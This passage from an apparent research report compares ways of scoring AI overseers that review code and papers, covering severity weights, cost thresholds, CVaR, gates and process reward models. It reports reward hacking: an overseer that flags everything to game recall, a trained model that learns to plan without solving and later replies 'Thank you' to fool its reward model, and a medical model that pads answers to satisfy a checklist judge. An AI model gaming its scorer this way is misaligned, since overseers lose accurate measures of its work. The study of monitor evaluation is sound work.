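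An overseer that finds every class of defect at the same rate has a covariance of zero, so changing the weights doesn't change its score. Weighting lowers a score only if the overseer does worse on heavier defects than on lighter ones. TreeReview, the AI reviewer of research papers, did better on minor flaws than on critical ones, so giving critical flaws more weight would lower its score. The human reviewers did better on critical flaws, so their score would rise.

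With more than two severity classes, an overseer can do worse on heavier defects overall without doing worse on critical ones. Suppose another overseer finds both critical defects, 9 of the 18 major ones and 72 of the 80 minor ones. Its weighted recall is 76%, lower than its unweighted recall of 83% entirely because of the major defects it missed. Experimenters should therefore publish recall for each class alongside the weighted figure, which also lets readers recalculate the score with their own weights.

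### Are the weights arbitrary?

Severity classes rank defects but don't specify how much worse one class is than another. People can agree that a critical defect is worse than a major one, and a major one worse than a minor one, and still have no reason to weight them 25, 5 and 1 rather than 3, 2 and 1. *Assessment of Traditional Demerits and a New Ordinal Alternative* (2013) calls demerits "theoretically flawed" for this reason.

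The order alone is sometimes enough to choose an overseer. To see when, count the misses at or above each level of severity:

| Misses | Overseer A | Overseer B |
|---|---|---|
| Minor or worse | 8 | 26 |
| Major or worse | 4 | 2 |
| Critical | 2 | 0 |

Weighted loss is the minor weight times the count of all misses, plus the increase in weight from minor to major times the count of major or worse misses, plus the increase from major to critical times the count of critical misses. For A this is 1 × 8 + 4 × 4 + 20 × 2 = 64, as before. If the weights rise with severity, neither increase is negative, so an overseer with fewer misses on all three counts has the lower loss whatever the exact weights are. This rule can't rank A and B, because A has fewer misses in total but more of the serious ones.

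Experimenters can then ask how heavy a critical miss has to be before the ranking changes. If a critical defect weighs c, A's loss is 14 + 2c and B's is 34, so they tie when c is 10. For any two overseers that miss different numbers of critical defects, the break-even weight is:

break-even weight = (B's loss on other defects − A's loss on other defects) ÷ (A's critical misses − B's critical misses)

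Here that is (34 − 14) ÷ (2 − 0) = 10. The major weight drops out because both overseers miss two major defects. Applying weights from several sources to the running example gives these scores:

| Weights | Minor, major, critical | Overseer A | Overseer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain recall | 1, 1, 1 | 92.0% | 74.0% |
| Critical counted as major | 1, 5, 5 | 86.7% | 81.1% |
| Break-even | 1, 5, 10 | 82.1% | 82.1% |
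| MQM default | 1, 5, 25 | 70.9% | 84.5% |
| Parliament's multipliers | 1, 3, 30 | 63.9% | 84.5% |
| Later demerits (omitting the 50) | 1, 10, 100 | 51.3% | 90.4% |

The scores vary a lot, especially A's, so a single weighted recall figure means little without its weights. The ranking is much steadier. Every published scheme here that has a critical class puts B first, and A leads only when a critical miss counts as less than ten minor ones. Someone choosing between the two overseers only needs to decide whether erasing a customer database is worse than ten misspelled comments, which is easier than deciding whether the right weight is 25 or 100. Experimenters can answer the objection that the weights are arbitrary by reporting results over a range of weights, along with the weight at which the ranking changes. If that weight had been 40, reasonable people could have disagreed about which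 overseer was better, and the experimenters should have said so.

This reply is limited because the break-even weight depends on the mix of defects as well as on the overseers. The weight is 10 when the test contains 80 minor defects and 100 when it contains 800. Experimenters could raise it a lot just by planting more typos, so they should calculate it for a mix that resembles the real work.

*Assessment of Traditional Demerits and a New Ordinal Alternative* compared demerits with a statistical model that uses only the order of the severity classes. Factories use demerits to monitor defects of different severity on a single chart, and the paper tested both methods on that task. The ordinal model is cleaner in theory, but a comparison of error rates found it no more powerful than demerits for this kind of monitoring.

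That result doesn't show that any particular weights are right for choosing between overseers, but the ordinal model wouldn't settle which overseer to choose either. It is a proportional odds model, which assumes that one group's odds of a bad result differ from another's by the same factor at every cutoff on the scale. No single factor fits A and B, because A's odds of missing a defect of any severity are about a quarter of B's (8 to 92 against 26 to 74), but its odds of missing a major or critical one are about twice B's (4 to 96 against 2 to 98).

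## Charging misses more than false alarms

Weighted recall ranks overseer B above overseer A, but it doesn't count B's 30 extra false alarms. Experimenters can account for them with an asymmetric loss, which assigns different penalties to misses and false alarms, usually a larger one to misses.

Severity weights compare misses only with other misses, so they don't show how many false alarms are worth accepting to avoid one miss. An asymmetric loss can't replace severity weights either. If every miss costs 1 and every false alarm costs c, A's total loss is 8 + 10c and B's is 26 + 40c, so A wins whatever c is. B has a chance only if its two critical catches count for more than A's extra minor ones. With weights of 1, 5 and 25, the totals are:

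A: 64 + 10c

B: 34 + 40c

The two overseers tie at a loss of 74 when c is 1. B is better if a false alarm has less weight than a minor miss, and A is better if it has more.

A false alarm may well deserve more weight than a minor miss. A developer can easily spend ten minutes dismissing a mistaken report, while an unclear variable name might never waste that much of anyone's time. That would favor A, but 25 may be too low a weight for a critical miss. If a critical miss weighs w and a false alarm weighs c, the overseers tie when w = 10 + 15c. Choosing B means judging that one critical catch is worth more than ten minor catches and 15 avoided false alarms. At ten minutes each, 15 false alarms take two and a half hours, which is little time to spend to keep a customer database. With the steeper demerit weights of 1, 10 and 100, B stays ahead until a false alarm weighs as much as six minor misses.

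### When to report a suspicion

The same costs determine what an overseer should do when it is unsure. It can report a suspected defect or say nothing, and the defect is either real or not, which gives four possible results:

| | Defect is real | Defect is not real |
|---|---|---|
| Report it | 0 | c (false alarm) |
| Say nothing | m (miss) | 0 |

Suppose the overseer thinks the defect is real with probability p. Reporting it has an expected cost of (1 − p)c, and saying nothing has an expected cost of pm. Reporting is at least as good when (1 − p)c ≤ pm, which rearranges to:

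report if p ≥ c ÷ (c + m)

This is the simplest case of a rule that Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derived for any decision between two options. If a false alarm costs 1, the thresholds for the three severity classes are:

| Suspected defect | Cost of a miss | Report if at least this likely | False alarms per real defect at the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 1 | 50% | 1 |
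| Major | 5 | 16.7% | 5 |
| Critical | 25 | 3.8% | 25 |

An overseer that follows the rule will often report things it believes are probably fine. Elkan gives the example of a bank that refuses a large credit card payment even though it is most likely legitimate. The thresholds depend only on the ratio of the penalty for a miss to the penalty for a false alarm, so doubling both leaves them unchanged.

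The table uses the same penalty for a false alarm in every class, which may not be right. A false report of a critical defect could halt a release, while one about a typo wastes a minute. If the penalty for a false report of a critical defect is 5, the threshold for critical defects rises from 3.8% to 16.7%.

A correct report isn't free either, because somebody has to confirm it. Trębacz and colleagues include this in the formula they use to describe what OpenAI's code reviewer should report:

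value of a report = P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Setting this value to zero gives Elkan's rule with the loss from checking added to both cells in the "report it" row. If checking incurs a loss of v and a false alarm does further damage f, the threshold becomes (v + f) ÷ (m + f). With v and f both at 0.5, the threshold rises from 50% to 67% for a minor defect, but only from 3.8% to 3.9% for a critical one. If the loss from a miss is smaller than the loss from the check, the threshold is above 100%, and the overseer should stay silent even when it is certain, as with the typo in a research notebook.

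Experimenters can also make mistakes when they fill in the table. Elkan's example is a widely used dataset of German loan applicants. Its cost table lists a cost to the bank of 5 for lending to somebody who defaults, 1 for refusing somebody who would have repaid, and 0 otherwise. A refusal leaves the bank with the same money whoever the applicant was, so both kinds of refusal should have the same cost. The 1 is the profit the bank missed by refusing, but the table doesn't include that profit when the bank lends to a good customer. A similar mistake is easy to make with overseers. If experimenters award 25 points for a critical catch and also deduct 25 for a critical miss, the two outcomes differ by 50 points. The threshold then falls to 1 in 51, or 2.0%, although the experimenters thought they had set the weight at 25.

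### Whether the probabilities are right

The rule works only if the overseer's probabilities are accurate. An overseer may rank its suspicions correctly but be far too confident about them. Elkan describes this problem in a simple statistical classifier whose probabilities tend to be too close to 0 or 1, and recommends finding a working threshold by experiment. For an overseer, this means checking in past reviews how often its "5%" suspicions were real.

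Even honest and accurate probabilities can be wrong outside the test. If the test contains far more serious defects than ordinary work does, an overseer that has adjusted to it will be too suspicious afterwards. Elkan proves a formula for correcting this, which is simplest with odds:

new odds = old odds × (odds of a defect in ordinary work ÷ odds of a defect in the test)

Suppose half of the outputs in a test contain a critical defect, compared with 1 in 50 in ordinary work. Evidence that makes a defect 50% likely in the test then makes it only 2% likely in ordinary work. Because the threshold for reporting is 3.8%, the overseer should report the suspected defect in the test but not in ordinary work. The formula assumes that only the frequency of defects has changed. If the planted defects also look different from natural ones, no simple correction will work.

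### Graded verdicts

Some overseers give a grade instead of reporting individual defects, and grades can be wrong by a little or a lot. Overrating bad work is usually more dangerous than underrating good work, because people will use the bad work, whereas they will only take a second look at the good work. The LINEX loss, named for its linear and exponential parts, captures this difference. Zellner (1986), in *Biased Predictors, Rationality and the Evaluation of Forecasts*, credits it to the economist Hal Varian, who introduced it in 1975 for assessing the value of real estate:

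loss = b × (e^(aΔ) − aΔ − 1)

Here Δ is the grade minus the true quality, b sets the overall scale, and a sets how steep and how lopsided the loss is. When a is positive, the loss grows almost exponentially as the grade rises above the true quality and almost in a straight line as it falls below. With a = 0.5 and b = 1, the losses are:

| Size of error | Overrating the work | Underrating the work | Ratio |
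|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 0.15 | 0.11 | 1.4 |
| 3 points | 1.98 | 0.72 | 2.7 |
| 6 points | 16.1 | 2.05 | 7.8 |

LINEX loss penalizes small errors about equally in either direction, but as errors grow, it penalizes leniency increasingly more than harshness. In Apollo Research's test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave a severity rating of 2 to the agent that changed live data, which was 6 points too low, and GPT-5.4 Nano gave an 8 to the one that saved a public token, which was 6 points too high. A score based on the average size of the error would treat these as equally bad, while LINEX loss penalizes Sonnet's error nearly eight times as much as Nano's.

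A grader that wants to minimize this loss should deliberately grade low. Zellner shows that if the grader's uncertainty follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance v, the best grade is:

best grade = μ − av/2

A grader that expects the work to deserve a 7, give or take 2 points (a variance of 4), should give it a 6. If its uncertainty is only 1 point, it should give a 6.75. Zellner was criticizing economists who treated any consistent bias in a forecast as a sign of irrationality. Forecasters in one survey had tended to underestimate inflation and overestimate growth, and Zellner pointed out that no one could tell from past errors alone whether they were irrational, unlucky in the period studied, or sensibly avoiding the worse mistake. An overseer whose grades are consistently a little harsh may likewise be doing what its users want.

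The main weakness of LINEX loss is its sensitivity to a. Raising a from 0.5 to 1 increases the penalty for a grade that is 6 points too high from 16 to 396, and few people have intuitions precise enough to choose between those numbers. A lowered grade also combines how good the work seems with how unsure the grader is. When experimenters can get a separate probability for each severity class, they can apply the costs themselves and keep both kinds of information. LINEX loss makes more sense when the overseer produces a single number and somebody will act on it directly.

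### F-beta and net benefit

Researchers often combine misses and false alarms with an F-score instead of a cost table. The general version, F-beta, comes from work on search engines by C. J. van Rijsbergen, whose textbook *Information retrieval* describes a user who attaches β times as much importance to recall as to precision. In terms of counts, it is:

F-beta = (1 + β²) × catches ÷ [(1 + β²) × catches + β² × misses + false alarms]

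In the denominator of Fβ, a miss counts β² times as much as a false alarm, not β times. F2 therefore counts a miss as four false alarms, and a weight of 25 requires a β of 5. The running example again shows why β can't substitute for severity. F1 is 91% for A and 69% for B, and F5 is 92% for A and 74% for B. Since A has both higher recall and higher precision, no value of β puts B ahead.

F-scores also weigh false alarms differently depending on how good the overseer is. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, prove that an overseer with accurate probabilities gets its best F1 by reporting every suspicion with a probability above half of that best F1. An overseer that can reach an F1 of 0.9 should report suspicions above 45%, which treats a miss as 1.2 times as bad as a false alarm. One that can reach only 0.4 should report suspicions above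 20%, which treats a miss as four times as bad. But a false alarm from either overseer takes the same ten minutes of the developer's time. Chzhen (2019), in *Optimal rates for F-score binary classification*, extends the result to other values of β, where the best threshold is the best score divided by 1 + β². For F5 the threshold is therefore at most 3.8%, the same as in the cost table, and it is that high only for a perfect overseer.

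An overseer with no ability to tell good work from bad gets its best expected F1 by flagging everything. Lipton and colleagues warn that this can go unnoticed when researchers calculate F1 for each category and average the results. They studied a system that tags medical articles with 26,853 possible labels. When the system lost the information it needed to recognize rare labels, maximizing the average led it to apply those labels often. Experimenters who average F1 over severity classes risk the same problem, because critical defects are rare and an overseer that can't recognize them would score best by calling everything critical.

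In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) compared 32 measures of medical prediction models and found that only F1 failed both of their tests. The first test was whether a measure is "proper", meaning that no model can score better on average than one that gives the correct probabilities. The second was whether it has a clear purpose, either describing statistical performance or weighing the consequences of errors correctly.

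One of the measures they recommend is net benefit, which Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin introduced in *Decision curve analysis* (2006). It starts from the probability t at which a patient would choose treatment, and works out the price of a false alarm from that:

net benefit = (true positives ÷ n) − (false positives ÷ n) × t ÷ (1 − t)

Vickers, Cronin and colleagues (2008), in *Extensions to decision curve analysis*, give the example of a man who would have a prostate biopsy if his risk of cancer were 20% or more. His choice implies that he considers a missed cancer four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. This uses the threshold rule in reverse, inferring the weight from the threshold, and it may be an easier way to find out how people weigh misses against false alarms. A manager who can't say how many false alarms a missed defect is worth may still be able to say how likely a data-loss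 bug would have to be before an engineer should spend an hour on it.

Net benefit can include severity weights too. In totals rather than averages, A's is 156 − 10c and B's is 186 − 40c. They tie at c = 1, as the total losses do, because each is the total weight of 220 minus the overseer's loss. The advantage of net benefit is that zero is the result of having no reviewer. A is worth using until a false alarm is as bad as 15.6 minor misses, but B stops being worth using at 4.65. Above that, switching B off is the right decision on these weights, even though B caught every critical defect.

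People won't agree on how heavily to weight a miss, so Vickers and colleagues plot net benefit over a range of thresholds. In their data on 740 men, 192 of whom had prostate cancer, using a statistical model was better than giving everyone a biopsy once the threshold reached about 10%. They thought most men's thresholds would fall between 10% and 40%, so they could judge the model useful without settling on an exact figure. Van Calster and colleagues report that even among clinicians, thresholds for more extensive surgery on a possible ovarian cancer ran from 5% to 40%. The most cautious would accept 19 unnecessary operations for each necessary one, and the least cautious only 1.5. Experimenters should expect at least as much disagreement about AI overseers, and can plot total loss against c in the same way.

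### CriticGPT and the unknown balance

OpenAI ran into this problem in June 2024 with CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that it trained to find bugs in code written by ChatGPT. McAleese and colleagues wanted critiques that would help people judge ChatGPT's answers, since those judgments served as training data. They didn't force the trade-off between serious catches and false claims into a single measure. Contractors instead rated each critique from 1 to 7 on several questions:

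- Did it catch a particular bug that the researchers had specified in advance?
- Did it leave out any clear and severe problems?
- Did it contain a nitpick?
- Did it contain a made-up problem?
- How good was it overall?

The researchers paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's answers and describe each bug as if reporting it in a code review. The contractors also ran an AI critic on the altered code and were supposed to keep a bug only if the critic missed it in at least one of three attempts. A second set contained bugs that ChatGPT had made by itself and that people had already caught. The planted bugs were more severe on average and harder to find.

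CriticGPT caught far more of the planted bugs than contractors who wrote their own critiques, even though the contractors had a median of five years' Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each critique. Other contractors, who didn't know who had written each critique, preferred CriticGPT's to the human ones more than 80% of the time on planted bugs and 63% of the time on natural ones. But CriticGPT invented more problems and made more nitpicks than people did. Contractors who worked with its suggestions fell in between, writing more thorough critiques than people working alone and inventing fewer problems than CriticGPT.

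The more claims a critique made, the more likely it was to catch the bug, and models that invented more problems also caught more real ones. McAleese and colleagues used this to build an adjustable critic. For each piece of code, the system generated 28 candidate critiques, and a separate model predicted how highly contractors would rate each one. The system then added a bonus for every problem a critique pointed out and chose the critique with the highest total. A larger bonus produced longer, more thorough critiques, but with more false claims. The researchers tried four bonus sizes and plotted the trade-offs as a curve. People working with CriticGPT did better than CriticGPT alone at any point on that curve.

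The researchers admitted that they didn't know which point on the curve was best. To find out, they would have had to train a model on the judgments produced at each point and compare the results, which was too expensive. In terms of the cost table, they had measured how many extra false alarms came with each extra catch, but nobody knew how much either mattered. The contractors' overall ratings offered a partial answer, since each contractor had to weigh missed bugs against invented ones. But the contractors often disagreed about which of two critiques was better, and agreed much more about whether a critique had caught the specified bug.

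CriticGPT is an old system, and its tests used short pieces of code rather than large projects. The right balance between misses and false alarms depends partly on who receives the reports, according to OpenAI's later work with a deployed reviewer. Trębacz and colleagues put precision first when the reader is a developer, who may start to ignore a noisy reviewer. For automated checks during training, they accept an over-sensitive checker in order to catch as many mistakes as possible. A false alarm there doesn't interrupt anybody, although too many can teach the model to write overly cautious code. The same overseer can therefore get different scores in the two uses, because c differs between them.

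### Rewarding the overseer that flags everything

Leaving false alarms out of a score is the same as setting c to zero. The reporting threshold is then also zero, so an overseer scores best by reporting anything that could possibly be a defect. This is true of plain recall, weighted recall and any score based only on the worst miss. Raising the severity weights doesn't help, because zero divided by any miss penalty is still zero.

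An overseer C could attach the same 50 stock warnings to every output, such as "this command may delete data" and "this input may be empty". If one of the 50 describes the real defect each time, C has 100% recall in every severity class and 4,900 false alarms. Its weighted recall beats B's 85%, although it hasn't reviewed anything. Even a small charge for false alarms puts C last. At c = 0.1, its total loss is 490, compared with 65 for A and 38 for B.

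In *Forecaster's Dilemma*, Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) describe a similar problem for weather and economic forecasters. The public tends to judge forecasters only after a disaster, by asking who predicted it. If so, they write, "always predicting calamity becomes a worthwhile strategy". Failing to predict a disaster can have severe consequences for forecasters. After an earthquake killed 309 people in the Italian city of L'Aquila in 2009, a court sentenced six scientists and an official to six years in prison over the lack of a warning. An appeals court later acquitted the scientists.

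Lerch and colleagues demonstrate the problem with a simulation of 10,000 cases. A "perfect" forecaster knows everything that can be known in advance about each outcome, though some luck remains. An uninformed forecaster always predicts the long-run average. An "extremist" takes the perfect forecast and adds 2.5 to it every time, which is a large error when the outcomes have a standard deviation of 1. The average size of their errors was:

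| Forecaster | All cases | Highest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.64 | 1.35 |
| Uninformed | 0.80 | 2.04 |
| Extremist | 2.51 | 1.16 |

The extremist is by far the worst forecaster overall but the best on the extreme cases. Its lead on those cases depends on how predictable the outcomes are. When Lerch and colleagues made luck less important, the perfect forecaster came first there too. An overseer that reliably recognizes critical defects is therefore unlikely to look worse than one that always raises the alarm, but when the defects are hard to recognize, the one that always raises the alarm can look better.

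Recall on critical defects has the same weakness, because only outputs that contain a critical defect affect it. So does a test made only of bugs that caused past incidents. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) argues that sorting forecasts by what happened afterwards is enough to bias the evaluation. Recall for each severity class is still worth reporting, but experimenters also need to show what the overseer did with work that had no such defect.

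Weighting the results by severity can cause the same trouble if the overseer gives probabilities. Suppose it estimates the chance that each output contains a critical defect, and experimenters score the estimates with a proper measure, so that honesty is the best policy. They then decide that critical defects matter more, and multiply the penalty by 25 whenever an output turns out to contain one. Lerch and colleagues give a general formula for the best response to such a weight. For a yes-or-no question it becomes:

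best answer = wp ÷ (wp + 1 − p)

When misses have a weight w of 25, an overseer that estimates a 10% chance of a defect gets its best expected score by reporting 74%. The experimenters wanted more care with critical defects, but this scoring rewards the overseer for exaggerating the chance of one.

Lerch and colleagues' remedy is to emphasize extremes through the question being scored instead of through the outcome. In their simulation, they scored every forecast on how well it predicted whether the outcome would be extreme, including the many cases where it wasn't. The perfect forecaster then ranked first again and the extremist last. Overseers could similarly be asked for the probability of a critical defect in every output. All their answers would be scored with an unweighted proper measure, and the cost table would be used afterwards to decide which suspicions to report. Elkan recommends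 the same order for training classifiers, with probabilities estimated first and costs applied only when making the decision.

Experimenters can also safely sort results by what the overseer predicted. For example, they can collect all the outputs it gave a 10% chance of a critical defect and check whether about one in ten had one. An overseer that always predicts a critical defect fails this check if most of the outputs turn out to be fine.

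## Scores set by the worst missed defect

With weights of 1, 5 and 25, overseer B beats overseer A on the 100 outputs. But weighted loss lets an overseer make up for missing severe defects by catching enough minor ones, so A would move back ahead if the test contained more than 200 minor defects and each overseer kept finding the same share of them. Experimenters can limit this by scoring overseers on their worst misses.

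### Four scores for the same misses

Each output in the running example contains one defect. An overseer's loss on an output is therefore the weight of the defect if it missed it, and 0 if it found it. From the worst down, the losses are:

A: 25, 25, 5, 5, 1, 1, 1, 1, then 92 zeros

B: 5, 5, then 24 ones and 74 zeros

The simplest score is the highest severity missed, which is 25 for A and 5 for B. It doesn't need exact weights, since labels like "critical" and "major" are enough. It also doesn't change with further misses of equal or lower severity, so B could miss every minor and major defect in the test and still score 5.

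A gate uses the same idea to pass or fail each overseer. If an overseer must catch every critical defect to pass, A fails and B passes. Experimenters can then rank the overseers that pass by an ordinary score, such as weighted recall.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average loss over a stated worst fraction of cases. The worst 5% of 100 outputs is the first five numbers in each list:

A: (25 + 25 + 5 + 5 + 1) ÷ 5 = 12.2

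B: (5 + 5 + 1 + 1 + 1) ÷ 5 = 2.6

The score depends heavily on the fraction used. Using the worst 1% gives the highest severity missed, and using 100% gives the ordinary average loss, which is 0.64 for A and 0.34 for B.

Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025) warn in *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* that a single percentile, such as the loss that only the worst 5% of outputs exceed, often understates the danger because it leaves out how bad the losses get beyond that point. The running example is an extreme case of this, with a 95th-percentile loss of 1 for both A and B.

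The fourth score, the root-mean-square loss, is a step between the average and the maximum. Square each loss, average the squares and take the square root:

A: √[(2 × 25² + 2 × 5² + 4 × 1²) ÷ 100] = 3.6

B: √[(2 × 5² + 24 × 1²) ÷ 100] = 0.86

Squaring makes a critical miss count 625 times as much as a minor one, instead of 25 times. This score therefore ranks overseers exactly as a weighted sum with weights of 1, 25 and 625 would, so it is still compensatory. A higher power, with the matching root, brings the score closer to the maximum.

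None of the four counts false alarms, so overseer C, with its 50 stock warnings, gets a perfect result on all of them.

### A third overseer

All four scores rank B above A, so another overseer will show more clearly how the scores differ. Suppose overseer D misses one critical defect and nothing else.

| | Overseer A | Overseer B | Overseer D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 92% | 74% | 99% |
| Weighted loss | 64 | 34 | 25 |
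| Root-mean-square loss | 3.6 | 0.86 | 2.5 |
| CVaR, worst 5% | 12.2 | 2.6 | 5.0 |
| Highest severity missed | 25 | 5 | 25 |
| Gate | Fail | Pass | Fail |

The maximum and the gate rank D level with A, which is hard to defend. A missed both critical defects, so D found everything that A found and seven more defects. D is therefore better whatever the weights are, and CVaR, the root-mean-square loss and the weighted sum all rank it above A.

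They disagree about whether D is better than B. D has the lowest weighted loss, but B comes first on CVaR and on the root-mean-square loss. The disagreement is really about how much a critical miss should count. If a critical defect weighs c, B comes out ahead of D when c is more than:

| Score | Weight at which B overtakes D |
|---|---|
| Weighted loss | 34 |
| CVaR, worst 5% | 13 |
| Root-mean-square loss | 8.6 |
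| Highest severity missed | 5 |

Moving from the average towards the maximum has much the same effect as giving critical defects more weight. The CVaR fraction matters in the same way, since B and D switch places at 17%, with B ahead at smaller fractions. Experimenters should therefore choose the fraction before they see the results.

The definition of CVaR can also change the ranking. *SHARP* (Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson, 2026), a study of social harm in AI models' answers, defines CVaR as the average of all losses at or above the 95th percentile. That works when nearly every loss is different, but severity classes produce many equal losses. D's 95th percentile is 0, so the average covers all 100 outputs and D's CVaR drops from 5.0 to 0.25. B's drops only to 1.3, so D moves into first place. Averaging the worst five losses avoids the problem.

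SHARP also gives some idea of how often CVaR changes a ranking. Three AI judges rated 11 models' answers to 901 socially sensitive prompts. Ranking the models by CVaR instead of average risk changed the order of only one pair, although Abhishek and colleagues emphasize how far apart the models' worst cases were. Gemini 1.5 Pro had a slightly higher average risk than Claude 3.5 Sonnet (0.463 against 0.449) but a lower CVaR (3.50 against 3.78).

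Their more useful suggestion is to set a limit on CVaR and exclude every model above it, whatever its average. This is a less absolute gate. With a limit of 10, B and D would pass and A would fail.

### When a weighted sum acts like a gate

A weighted sum behaves like a gate when the weight of one critical defect exceeds the combined weight of all the noncritical defects in the test. Here the combined weight is 80 × 1 + 18 × 5 = 170 points. With any critical weight above 170, every overseer that misses a critical defect has a higher loss than every overseer that misses no critical defects.

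An overseer that finds the two critical defects but misses the other 98 has a loss of 170. At the standard weight of 25 for a critical defect, D beats it with a loss of 25, and on CVaR the two tie at 5.0. If a critical defect weighs 171, D's loss is 171 and D ranks below that overseer. Anyone who adopts the gate accepts this ranking, and whether that is reasonable depends on what a critical miss would do.

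Even with a weight of 171, the sum isn't quite a gate, because it still gives D and A different totals (171 and 356). Unlike a gate, it also has to be adjusted as the test grows. With 800 minor defects instead of 80, the weight would have to exceed 890. The root-mean-square loss already passes this threshold in the running example, because the squared weight of a critical defect is 625 and the squares of all the others add up to 530. It would no longer pass with more than 175 minor defects.

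### Critical defects as a separate class in inspection

Factory inspectors often avoid the problem by never adding the classes together. Under the Department of Defense rules of 1989, inspectors judge each class of defect by its own limit and tighten or relax their checks for each class separately, so a supplier can't get lighter checks for critical defects through a good record on minor ones. Inspectors switch to tighter checks when two of five or fewer consecutive batches fail, and they may switch to lighter ones after ten consecutive batches pass.

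These limits still tolerate some defects, and the sampling plans don't cover limits stricter than one in 10,000. *MIL-DTL-51400A(EA)*, a US military product specification, requires inspectors to check every item for safety-critical characteristics and reject the whole batch if one item fails. For other characteristics, they check only a sample. ISO (2026), which replaces ISO's 1999 standard for sampling inspection, still treats critical defects separately, in a clause called "Special reservation for critical classes of nonconformities".

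A test of an overseer can easily use a separate account for each class of defect, but it can't check every item, because it can contain only a sample of the critical defects the overseer will meet in use.

### Mandatory criteria in KWBench

Maloo (2026), in *KWBench*, applies a gate to AI models' professional work. The benchmark has 223 tasks, such as assessing an acquisition offer or reviewing a contract, in which the obvious approach is usually the wrong one. An AI judge checks each answer against 15 yes-or-no criteria: five mandatory, five good to have and five ideal. If an answer fails any mandatory criterion, it scores zero. Otherwise:

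score = 0.40 + 0.35 × share of good-to-have criteria met + 0.25 × share of ideal criteria met

One task is to write a performance improvement plan for a disruptive engineer who has already sued a former employer. If the plan contains one subjective goal, the engineer's lawyer can argue that the standard was biased, even if the other goals are well written. Maloo argues that averaging the criteria would overstate the value of such a plan. Every frontier model tested scored zero on this task.

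The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, passed the gate on 27.9% of tasks. On the tasks it failed, it still met about 60% of the good-to-have criteria, which a compensatory score would have given it credit for. Suppose an answer meets four of the five mandatory criteria, 60% of the good-to-have ones and none of the ideal ones. It would score 0.40 × 80% + 0.35 × 60% = 53% if the mandatory criteria earned partial credit, but it scores zero with the gate.

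Maloo had no human experts take the test, so nobody knows how many of them would pass the gate. The benchmark also relies on a single AI judge, and a gate magnifies the judge's mistakes. If the judge wrongly fails 5% of the mandatory criteria that answers meet, a perfect answer passes all five only 77% of the time.

A gate for overseers would have the same weakness. Suppose a test contains 20 critical defects, and the model that checks the overseer's reports against the list of defects wrongly counts 5% of correct reports as misses. An overseer that found all 20 would then pass only 36% of the time. Experimenters who use a gate should check every apparent critical miss by hand.

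### Scoring a chain of reasoning by its weakest step

Researchers who study AI reasoning face a similar choice. A process reward model is an AI model that scores each step of another model's reasoning. *VersaPRM* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists three ways to combine the step scores into one score for the whole chain: the average, the last step's score or the minimum. If nine steps score 0.95 and one in the middle scores 0.10, the average is 0.87, the last score is 0.95 and the minimum is 0.10. The minimum makes sense for a proof, because one false step leaves the conclusion unproved.

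Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) noticed in *Stop Summation* that researchers often used the minimum of the step rewards to choose between finished answers but their sum to train models. They compared the two methods in training. A process reward model, trained on steps that people had labeled right or wrong, scored each step of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's work on about 8,000 mathematics problems. In one version, each step's credit was the sum of the rewards from that step onwards. In the other, the credit came from the worst step, and steps after it got none.

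With summed rewards, training collapsed at step 25. By step 80, the model's average score on five mathematics tests had fallen from 39.5 before training to about 30. The reward model tended to score steps that planned an approach ("thinking" steps) higher than steps that attempted the solution, so the model being trained learned to plan without solving anything. With minimum-based rewards, training stayed stable for more than 200 steps and the average score rose to 49.3.

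The minimum delayed the gaming but didn't prevent it. At about step 270, the model began to reply with "Thank you" or nothing, and the reward model scored these replies highly. The minimum can only be as good as the reward model's judgments of individual steps, and some of those were wrong. Supplying verified answers for a tenth of the problems stabilized training and raised the average score to 53.3.

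Unlike this experiment, which trained the producer of the work, *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2026) trained the checker, so it is the closest precedent for overseers. Jia, Fang and colleagues trained a process reward model to find the first error in a solution, using only labels for whether the final answer was right. They assumed that a chain of reasoning is wrong if any step is wrong, so the chain's chance of being wrong should match that of its worst step.

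Scoring by the pure maximum failed when Jia and colleagues tried it. The checker gave meaningful scores only at the end of each solution and the same uninformative value everywhere else. Its score at each point covers all the steps so far, so the final score alone could indicate whether the solution was wrong, and training did not require the checker to locate the error.

A weighted average that gives more weight to the worst step worked better. A temperature setting controls how much more. At values near zero the average approaches the maximum, and at large values it approaches the plain average. On a test of finding the first error, the checker reached an average F1 of 40.2, compared with 38.1 for the best rival method trained on the same model. With a smaller model, the scores were 37.6 and 30.9.

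The main experiments used a temperature of 1, at which the worst step can have at most 2.7 times the weight of the best one, so the result is much closer to an average than to a maximum. In a separate comparison of training methods, the best temperature was 0.2, at which the ratio can reach 148. The best setting evidently depends on the data. Jia and colleagues also treated all errors as equally serious, so their results don't show how to score a checker whose misses differ in severity.

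### Failure clauses that extra credit can't offset

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (September 2026) showed how badly a compensatory score can go wrong in training. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B to answer medical questions. An AI judge checked each answer against a list of typically 20 to 30 criteria, and the reward was the weighted sum of the results. The model's score on criteria like those used in training (coverage) rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while its score on separate criteria written by physicians (appropriateness) fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When a user wrote only that their baby had a fever, the trained model replied with almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that question.

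The researchers had found the cause by editing the untrained model's answers and seeing how the reward changed. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered the reward by 0.9 points, no more than a harmless paraphrase changed it. Naming one extra item from the checklist, without discussing it, raised the reward by 7.3 points. A model could therefore omit the most important recommendation, name another checklist item and still get a higher reward.

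Their remedy was to sort the criteria into two to five groups. A group earns its points only if the answer meets every criterion in it and doesn't trigger the group's failure clause. This clause describes something that spoils the whole group, such as delaying urgent care, and nothing else in the group can win the points back. They compared several versions:

| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
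|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
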